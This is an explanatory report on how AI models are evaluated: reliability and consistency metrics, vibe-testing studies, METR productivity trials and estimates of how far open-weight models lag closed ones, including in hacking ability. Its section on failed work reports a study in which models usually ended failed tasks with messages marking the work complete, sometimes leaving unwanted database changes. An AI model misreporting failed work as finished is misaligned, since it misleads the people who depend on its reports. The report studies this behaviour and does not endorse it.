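| Share of given answers that are wrong | 13% | 23% |

Model D has a much better non-hallucination rate, yet users have more reason to doubt its answers. The non-hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge, and accuracy determines how often that happens.

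Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. The index also penalises harmful errors to a small extent, since a model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks something it should have left alone. But the index does not reward consistency over repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis measures that consistency with pass^5 in a separate data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, which is not part of the index.

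### Reordered and reworded questions

A model's decision should not depend on the order in which its options appear. AA-Symmetry tests this for "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. Artificial Analysis moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and compares the decisions. If the model's preferred option changes, it scores zero on that question. Otherwise, its score depends on how much the probability p of that option varies. With K options, the calculation is:

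adjusted probability = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

score = 1 − (highest adjusted probability − lowest adjusted probability)

Suppose a model chooses the same one of four options in two versions of a question, with a probability of 85% in one and 70% in the other. The adjusted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the model scores 0.8. A model that always chose the same wrong answer with the same confidence would score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. AA-Symmetry makes up 15% of the firm's Decision Index and is not part of the Intelligence Index.

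Other tests on the Decision Index reward calibration. Each answer gets 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²) points, where p is the probability the model gives its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that claims 90% confidence instead of 60% scores 7.5 points more when it is right and 22.5 points less when it is wrong, so the higher claim raises its average score only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

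Rabanser and colleagues tested models on longer tasks, rewording each request in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models' success rates fell much more than others'. Most models still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail at random, so ordinary differences in phrasing caused more problems than technical faults. A public benchmark with one fixed wording per task cannot show this weakness.

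### Failed work that looks finished

People who leave a model unsupervised depend on it to report problems. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85% of them, the model ended the conversation normally, with a final message that marked the work as complete and asked no question. In 81%, it had also made at least one change to the records, so a glance at the activity log would have suggested progress.

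The 85% is an upper limit on false reports of success, because a model could end a conversation normally after admitting failure. Even so, a company cannot find most failures by looking for conversations that broke off. In 43% of the failures, the problem was more than missing work, because the database contained a change that should not have been there.

Errors of this kind vary in severity. In the customer service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But an AI model judged the violations, and the test had only 26 tasks, too few to show how often rare, serious violations would occur.

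### Whether reliability has kept pace

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. They ran each model five times on the 26 customer service tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability rose only moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved most, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

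This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring steadier behaviour. But the overall score understates progress that users would notice. Several robustness measures were already near their maximum, so they could not rise much. Under the consistency formula, always failing also scores the same as always succeeding, so a model that went from failing at most tasks to succeeding at most of them might show no improvement.

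METR's horizons suggest faster progress. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still large. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 17 months for the 80% horizon to grow from GPT-5's 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, which is GPT-5's 50% horizon. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their similar growth is weaker evidence than similar growth in two separate measurements would be.

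The results from Li and colleagues include newer models and allow a comparison within each company. The last column shows how many of the 507 tasks a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed:

| Older → newer model | Average success rate | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 5 | 32% → 67% | 70 → 241 | 215 → 160 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-6 Astra | 65% → 58% | 128 → 231 | 334 → 129 |
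| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 38% → 57% | 16 → 68 | 411 → 408 |

Claude became more successful and more consistent. OpenAI's newer model had a lower average than the older one but was far more consistent. A ranking by average success would show a decline, but a company that automates routine work might see a large improvement. Kimi's average rose by 20 points, yet its results were mixed on almost as many tasks as before.

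## How practitioners test models and where they go wrong

Li and colleagues could give each model 20 attempts at every task because a program marked the results. People who use models at work rarely have such a program. They try a new model on a few of their own tasks and form an opinion, which many call "vibe-testing". Vibe-testing can reveal differences in taste and reliability that benchmarks leave out, but it can also mislead people badly.

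### Personal tests

Some users keep a private set of test prompts. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang suggests building one from everyday failures. Whenever a leading model fails a coding task in one attempt, ezyang considers saving the task with an automatic check. One saved task asks for a program that converts a recording of a terminal session into plain-text frames. The model had the source code of a similar program but did not exactly reproduce that program's rule for when to start a new frame. The idea comes from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who built a set of nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with language models.

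A private set of test tasks suits its owner's work, and developers are unlikely to have trained on it. ezyang would like people to publish their sets so that developers can learn what users need, but published tasks could end up in training data.

Users can also replay larger pieces of past work. A programmer can save the state of a project when asking for a change, and later have another model make the same change. It takes less work to save the conversation up to the point where a model went wrong and let another model continue it. ezyang warns that earlier choices in a conversation influence what comes next, and that a different model might have made different choices. Saved conversations are therefore better for testing new instructions than for comparing models.

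Goedecke often gives a model a task while he works on it himself. If the model fails, he loses little time, and if it succeeds, its answer may include something he missed. He understands the problem well enough to judge the answer, but testing a new model this way is slow because he has to do the work too. He trusts quick tests less, such as Willison's habit of asking every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. If one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better.

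Many users also notice how much correction a model needs. Parrott, who reviewed GPT-6 Astra with colleagues for a newsletter, liked its writing and designs. But the reviewers kept using Claude Fable 5.1, which did better on complicated apps. Astra also tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements, which somebody had to remove.

### A study of vibe-testing

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they test models. Nearly all had a technical background, about half were AI experts, and 92% used AI tools daily. Of these volunteers, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Respondents could choose several answers to each of these questions:

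| Question | Common answers |
|---|---|
| How do you test models? | Tasks from my own work (73%), side-by-side comparison (65%), checking tone or style (49%), vague instructions (45%), repeating a prompt (39%), personal test prompts (39%) |
| What matters most in an answer? | Correctness (92%), clarity (59%), fit with my work (41%), tone (33%), consistency (20%) |
| What do benchmarks fail to measure well? | Fit with my work (61%), style or tone (41%), handling of vague requests (34%), consistency (32%) |

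Half of respondents make up their prompts as they go when testing models, and only 10% use a consistent set. Only 39% typically repeat a prompt, so the rest could easily mistake one lucky answer for a reliable ability.

The survey gives mixed support to the complaint that benchmarks do not match experience. When Itzhak and colleagues asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested, 86% said yes. But anyone who tries many models will probably meet such a case eventually. When asked how closely their impressions usually match benchmark results, half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and fewer than a quarter chose 3 or lower. These users seem to regard benchmarks as a fair guide with memorable exceptions. They also volunteered for a survey about vibe-testing, so they probably value it more than most people do.

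Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a subjective judgement. The researchers used two language models to pick out the individual tests, then checked and corrected the results. They chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what testers do but not how often.

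The researchers used both sources to derive a formal account of vibe-testing, in which a user personalises both the prompt and the criteria for judging the answer. They list seven ways in which prompts vary, including the type of task, the amount of real-world context, how much the user leaves unsaid and how strict the constraints are. They also list eleven aspects of how users compare answers, including correctness, clarity, mental effort for the reader, fit with the user's work, and "friction", which covers models that ignore constraints or are hard to steer.

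This account helps explain disagreements between users. Two programmers may prefer different models because they asked for different things, or because they wanted different qualities in the same answers. They can find out which by trying each other's prompts. If they then agree, the difference in prompts caused the disagreement.

### How often the preferred model changed

Itzhak and colleagues automated the process to see whether personalisation changes which model wins. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants short answers. A language model rewrote 100 simple programming problems to suit each user, without changing the underlying task. For example, a request to add up a list of numbers might become a request for help with a statistics course.

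Two models then answered each version. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, that answer won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers on seven qualities, weighted by the imaginary user's priorities. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to reduce any preference based on position. As a control, the researchers also reworded the prompts without adding anything personal.

These are GPT-5.1's win rates against two other OpenAI models, the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and the older GPT-4o:

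| Opponent | Imaginary user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| | Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| | AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| | Intermediate | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| | AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

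The study made 16 comparisons, testing four pairs of models with each of four users. Personalised prompts clearly reversed the preference in five of them, four of which are in the table. In the fifth, the advanced developer switched from the smaller to the larger of two Qwen models. In four more comparisons, a roughly even split became a clear preference. Neutral rewording caused no clear reversals.

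Correctness had little to do with the original preferences, because both models in each GPT pair solved about 93% of the original problems. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers, while GPT-OSS-20B gave long, tutor-like ones. A beginner would prefer the longer answers, unless the prompt asked for an explanation and GPT-5.1 supplied one.

All five reversals favoured the newer or larger model, so personal prompts moved preferences towards the order expected from most capability rankings. The study shows that the wording of a request matters a great deal, but not that personal testing overturns those rankings.

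The choice of judges is a serious weakness. The three judges, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, also competed in the study. When Itzhak and colleagues excluded models' votes on their own answers, GPT-5.1's personalised win rate with the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%, which changed the winner. In another check, Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge. The beginner still preferred GPT-OSS-20B on the personalised prompts in that check, so one of the five reversals disappeared.

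The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, they agreed with one another only 40% of the time and with the AI judges 50% of the time, no better than chance. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive. The reversals depend on the personalised prompts, so it is still unclear whether real users' preferences would also reverse.

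The students also had to imagine somebody else's needs. A programmer who tests a model for her own work knows what she needs, so her judgement may be more consistent than theirs.

### Finding the traits people notice

Dunlap and colleagues presented an earlier method, *VibeCheck*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It starts from the answers instead of the user. A language model reads pairs of answers from two models and proposes traits that seem to distinguish the two models, such as friendliness or formality. AI judges then decide which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. Dunlap and colleagues look for traits that the judges can apply consistently, that separate the two models and that help predict which answer people prefer.

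*VibeCheck* compared answers from Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 in real conversations and found Llama friendlier, funnier and somewhat more controversial. Using these traits, it could tell which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but it could predict which answer people preferred only 61% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Itzhak and colleagues say that *VibeCheck* describes the preferences of a whole population, which may differ from those of any one user.

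### Interviewing a model for a job

In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argues that a company should choose a model the way it hires an employee. In one of his own informal tests, a model must write a paragraph about a person who has 47 words left to speak in their life and is holding their newborn child. This tests both taste and accuracy, because the story has to be good and the count has to be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost track of the count. GPT-5 got it right, but Mollick doubted that someone in that situation would use up all 47 words.

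Mollick thinks such tests are good enough for individuals but not for companies, whose choice of model may affect thousands of decisions. To show why, he asked several models, ten times each, to rate the viability of GuacaDrone, an invented company that delivers guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were quite consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical, and Mollick would have given it 2 or less.

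Repeating the question showed that the differences were not due to chance, which a company that asked only once could not have known. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the idea has no known outcome to check them against. A company could learn more by asking about past proposals whose results it knows, provided the models cannot have read about them.

Mollick's example of a thorough interview is GDPval, a test by OpenAI. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed realistic projects that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then completed them. A third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI, and spent over an hour on each question. The best models beat the human experts in fields such as software development, but lost to pharmacists and industrial engineers. OpenAI had an interest in the results, but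 Claude did better than OpenAI's own models as a financial adviser.

Mollick recommends repeating the interview several times a year as new models appear. The main objection to this approach is that few companies can spare that much of their experts' time.

### Small samples and familiar models

Most practitioners try far fewer tasks than a benchmark does. Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of a user's tasks and model B on 80%, and the user gives each model ten tasks. If the results are independent, B will come out ahead only about 60% of the time, A will 22% of the time, and they will tie 18% of the time. It takes about 100 tasks per model for B to come out ahead 95% of the time. A user can notice a large difference quickly, but the leading models are often close.

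Saving only the tasks that a model failed, as ezyang does, biases the test against that model. Suppose models A and B each succeed on 80% of a programmer's tasks, and their failures are independent. The programmer normally uses A and has saved 20 of its failures. B should solve about 16 of those, so it looks far better than A although the two are equally good. Real models fail on many of the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. Testing on a random sample of past tasks, including A's successes, would remove the bias.

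The same effect can produce excitement in the first week after a release. People try a new model on tasks their old one could not do, so any success looks like progress. They have not yet found out what the old model could do that the new one can't. Early testers can also underrate a model, as Goedecke found with GPT-5. The early reactions to Kimi K3 need the same caution.

Habit can put a new model at a disadvantage, because users gradually adapt their prompts and tools to the model they know, and its replacement has to work with the same instructions. The effort of testing also keeps people with their current model. Goedecke went on using GPT-5-Codex for most tasks while he decided whether to spend time on Gemini 3 Pro and a newer GPT model. Familiarity seems to matter even within a conversation, since Arena's voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

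People who know which model they are judging can be influenced by its reputation. A user who expects Claude to write well may read the same paragraph more generously with Claude's name on it. The review of GPT-6 Astra included an accidental blind test. Astra wrote the first draft of the review, and Parrott's colleague Dan Shipper thought Parrott had written it. This was only one draft and one reader, but Shipper could not have favoured or penalised the draft for being Astra's work.

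Some testers also have something to sell. MindStudio, which sells AI software and benefits from readers' interest in new models, published *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* on its blog. The article compares the two models on presentations, sales copy, tax preparation and an audit of email subscriptions. Its results could still be right, and it found strengths in both models. But DataCamp, a training company, ran its own hands-on comparison and reached a contradictory conclusion about which model costs less. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the contradiction to differences in prompts, reasoning effort, harness and the reuse of stored text. Both findings could be accurate for the jobs tested.

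### Developers' beliefs and the clock

The best-known evidence that experienced users can misjudge AI comes from METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task.

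When the rules allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes after review, and recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as:

change in time = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results imply these times with AI:

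| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. Using AI changed their estimate of the time saved by only four percentage points. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice, so a programmer who finished a task with AI in two hours never saw how long it would have taken without it. People who try one model on Monday's work and another on Tuesday's have the same problem.

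The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if AI had added only 2% to the programmers' time, their belief would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more reliable conclusion than the slowdown. The programmers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, but any enthusiasm for AI would probably have made it look faster in those reports, so it cannot easily explain the slowdown.

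The trial has limits as evidence about rankings. The programmers knew their large projects extremely well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Less experienced people, or people working on unfamiliar code, might have benefited. The trial also compared AI with no AI, rather than one model with another. Users who overestimate every model's help by 40 points can still rank the models correctly, and their ranking goes wrong only if they overestimate some models more than others, for example because one has a more pleasant manner or writes code faster but leaves more to repair.

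### METR's later updates

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial's results are unreliable. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

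Both figures probably understate the benefit. More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

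METR (2026) concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the new data is very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown found in 2025 therefore no longer describes current tools. The 2025 study's finding about self-assessment has not been retested as directly, and people may have become better at judging tools they now use all day.

A METR (2026) survey gives some reason to doubt workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but did not. Speed is also a poor substitute for value, because people may save a lot of time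 on tasks that matter little, such as making an attractive chart they would otherwise have skipped.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected or do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

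### What makes an impression good evidence

Practitioners can avoid many of these errors with fairly simple precautions. The most useful is blinding, or hiding which model produced which answer. GDPval's graders, METR's open-source maintainers and Itzhak and colleagues' students all worked this way. But *VibeCheck* suggests that removing names is not always enough, because a model's style can identify it. Finished work, such as a working program or a report in the company's standard format, gives fewer clues than a chat.

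Repeated comparisons show whether a preference is more than luck. If two models are equally good, one of them will still win at least seven out of ten blind comparisons about a third of the time, but nine or more only about 2% of the time. A tester should use different tasks for most comparisons, and repeat some tasks with the same model to check its consistency.

Testers should also decide what counts as better before they see the answers. Otherwise, a person who likes one of the pelicans can decide afterwards that spokes matter more than pedals. The criteria can be simple, such as how many corrections the work needs before it is usable, or whether the tester would accept it from a colleague. With a fixed standard, like the one Hong applied to Epoch's own work, testers can also find that the better of two models is still not good enough.

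Agreement between users adds a great deal of evidence if they judge independently. If each user has a 60% chance of identifying the better model, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. But 25 people who have all read the same enthusiastic post may be little more reliable than one person. The *TASTE* study found that even experts who judge separately may not share a clear preference.

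METR recently tested a design that depends much less on opinion. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

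This trial comes closer to answering a practitioner's usual question than the 2025 trial did, because it compares two models used by people doing real work. The program's running time also gives a score that does not depend on whether participants enjoyed using the model. However, this was a pilot with a single task, and success at that task is unusually easy to measure. A similar trial of work such as writing or design would still need blind judges to compare the results.

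## How far open-weight models trail, by each measure

METR's pilot compared two closed models. Most of the evidence on open-weight models comes from benchmarks, and researchers usually express it as a lag in months. Estimates published since October 2025 range from about three to ten months, depending on which tests researchers choose and how they count the months.

### From scores to months

A May 2026 study of 17 benchmarks used the simplest method. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually one every five percentage points, and recorded which models passed each threshold first:

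lag = release date of the first open-weight model above the threshold − release date of the first closed model above it

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds before any other model. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed several of the same thresholds. The lag is therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, starts from the same OpenAI model but averages scores from several reasoning benchmarks. On that average, R1 was still 12.1 points short. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months. Both figures can be right, because a model can match another on some thresholds long before it does so on average.

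### Looking backward and looking forward

The 4.3 months is the age, in January 2025, of the closed model that the best open-weight model had just matched. It is also how long open-weight developers would need, counting from September 2024, to match the best closed model at that time. The two measurements are equal once both dates are known.

For current models, researchers can only answer the backward question, because today's best closed models have passed thresholds that no open-weight model has reached, and those lags have not ended. Averaging only the lags that have ended would make the forward lag look too short, since it would include the quick catch-ups and leave out the slow ones.

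The time open-weight models took to match past closed models is a poor forecast of how long they will take to match current ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever measured. That summer, the best open-weight models matched closed models from before those jumps. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

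The study of 17 benchmarks also counts old gaps that a new model closes late. Suppose closed models reach 20% on a test in January and 40% in June, while the best open-weight model stays at 15% until a new one scores 42% in December. Most people would say the new model is six months behind, because it has matched June's leader. The study records that six-month lag for the 40% threshold, but also an 11-month lag for the 20% threshold. This is how Kimi K2.5 got a lag of about ten months on one benchmark, although it was closer to the leaders than that. The method treats past and present gaps alike, which helps when comparing years, but it produces longer lags than finding the newest closed model that an open-weight one can match.

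### Four months or eight

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 on its capabilities index, the ECI, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. It disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned with OpenAI's o1-mini.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or eight index points, from January to May 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag in months is the time since that date.

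This test is lenient. Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark scores and recalculates the index. If the open-weight model beats a former leader in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if it is probably worse. The rule also favours models with few or erratic scores, since a wide margin of error makes a tie harder to rule out. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

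The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Under the stricter rule, Epoch would start counting on the last day before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, giving a lag of five months at Kimi's release. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would give more than eight months.

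The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the lag from the release of the model that the open-weight model matched. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind. Epoch's estimate was four months. The two estimates would differ considerably even if the organisations agreed on every score, because they measure the lag differently.

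### CAISI's eight months

Like Epoch, CAISI adapted item response theory, but it used a simpler equation in which every task has the same slope:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model's ability − task's difficulty)))

CAISI converts the abilities to an Elo-like scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

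DeepSeek's own results had shown its model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's scores explain much of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
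| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores close to the closed models on the first three benchmarks and far behind them on the last three, which DeepSeek did not include in its own report.

Several of CAISI's choices leave its eight-month figure open to criticism. It weighted five fields equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles made up two fifths of the result. Someone who mainly needs help with mathematics would notice hardly any lag. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and it capped the computation on PortBench, which could hurt a model that works at greater length. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are about six points below the official ones because it averages the results differently. This lowers both closed models' scores about equally, so it is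 unlikely to have created the gap.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. This gave CAISI less room for bias, though it may also seem an interested party because it is an American agency comparing American and Chinese models. The eight-month estimate is reasonable for this mix of tests, but a different mix could easily give four or ten.

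Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese company's model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This does not show that the gap had narrowed by two months in general, because the assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with DeepSeek's 44%.

### The lag in hacking ability

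Governments pay special attention to hacking because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. The lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the second, a model must break into simulated computer networks step by step without help. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

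On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. In the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released.

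UK AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 showed a lag of six to ten months, so the new range of four to seven months is shorter. But the institute has only a few simulated networks and considers their results weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan.

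Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag, based on the length of hacking tasks that models could complete. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, which implies a lag of about four months. The latest estimate, a result from 16 October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is longer. It puts GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, six to seven months behind.

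The April jumps are a likely reason for the longer lag. Epoch's estimate came six months after mid-April, so GLM-5.3 had apparently not caught up with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. When closed models improve suddenly, the backward lag grows by only a day each day until an open-weight model catches up.

A gap in scores shows such a jump immediately. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall when the British and American institutes jointly tested it in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A defender who heard only that open-weight models were "four to seven months behind" might not expect such a large difference.

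Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. A poor score for Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking tests would therefore partly reflect that decision and be weak evidence of what Moonshot could build.

### Three points, twelve or twenty-six

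Composite indices measure the gap in points. The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index changed that gap more than any model release that year. On 24 October, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the old version. Three days later, on the new version, Kimi was 11 points below Astra, and its distance from the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had grown from three points to twelve.

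Artificial Analysis also gave a larger gap of 26 points, which counted only models that people could already download. The best of these, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. Kimi was excluded because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The figure was out of date within eight days, when Moonshot posted them, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. EconoTimes put Kimi's score in early December at about 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points below the 58 that Opus 5.5 had scored in October.

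Because version 5 of the index relies mostly on private tests, readers could conclude that the old public tests had hidden a large gap. However, Artificial Analysis changed much more than the share of private data. It removed three tests, added two and replaced three others with revised or harder versions. It also changed the weights. The published scores show where most of the twelve points come from:

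| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points. Nearly 7 come from Terminal-Bench-Science, a public benchmark, and HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of a public exam. The two private tests contribute a little over 4, unless Kimi's score on FrontierCode is well below 28%, the best result of any open-weight model. So private data alone cannot explain most of the wider gap.

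Developers have had little time to train towards a new public test, so it can work like a private one for a while. That might explain some of the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science. But the tests are also harder, and leaving out the easiest CritPt problems probably makes Kimi's gap look larger.

Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. That public test stayed in the index, although Kimi's output sometimes included the test's hidden rules before Kimi could have seen them. Even if Kimi passed some tasks only because of that leak, it would still be close to the leaders on this test, but it trails badly on scientific computing, which it also does in a terminal.

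### Public and private tests

In the most direct comparison, the study of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The researchers suspect that open-weight developers train more towards public tests or remove less of the test material from their data. They also speculate that the lag is probably longer on real work than on the private tests.

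The two groups of benchmarks differ in other ways. The public group includes GSM8K and MMLU, old tests on which nearly all current models score close to the maximum. A test cannot show a lag when every model scores about 95%. These two probably have little effect on the current estimate, though, because they mainly supply data for 2023 and 2024.

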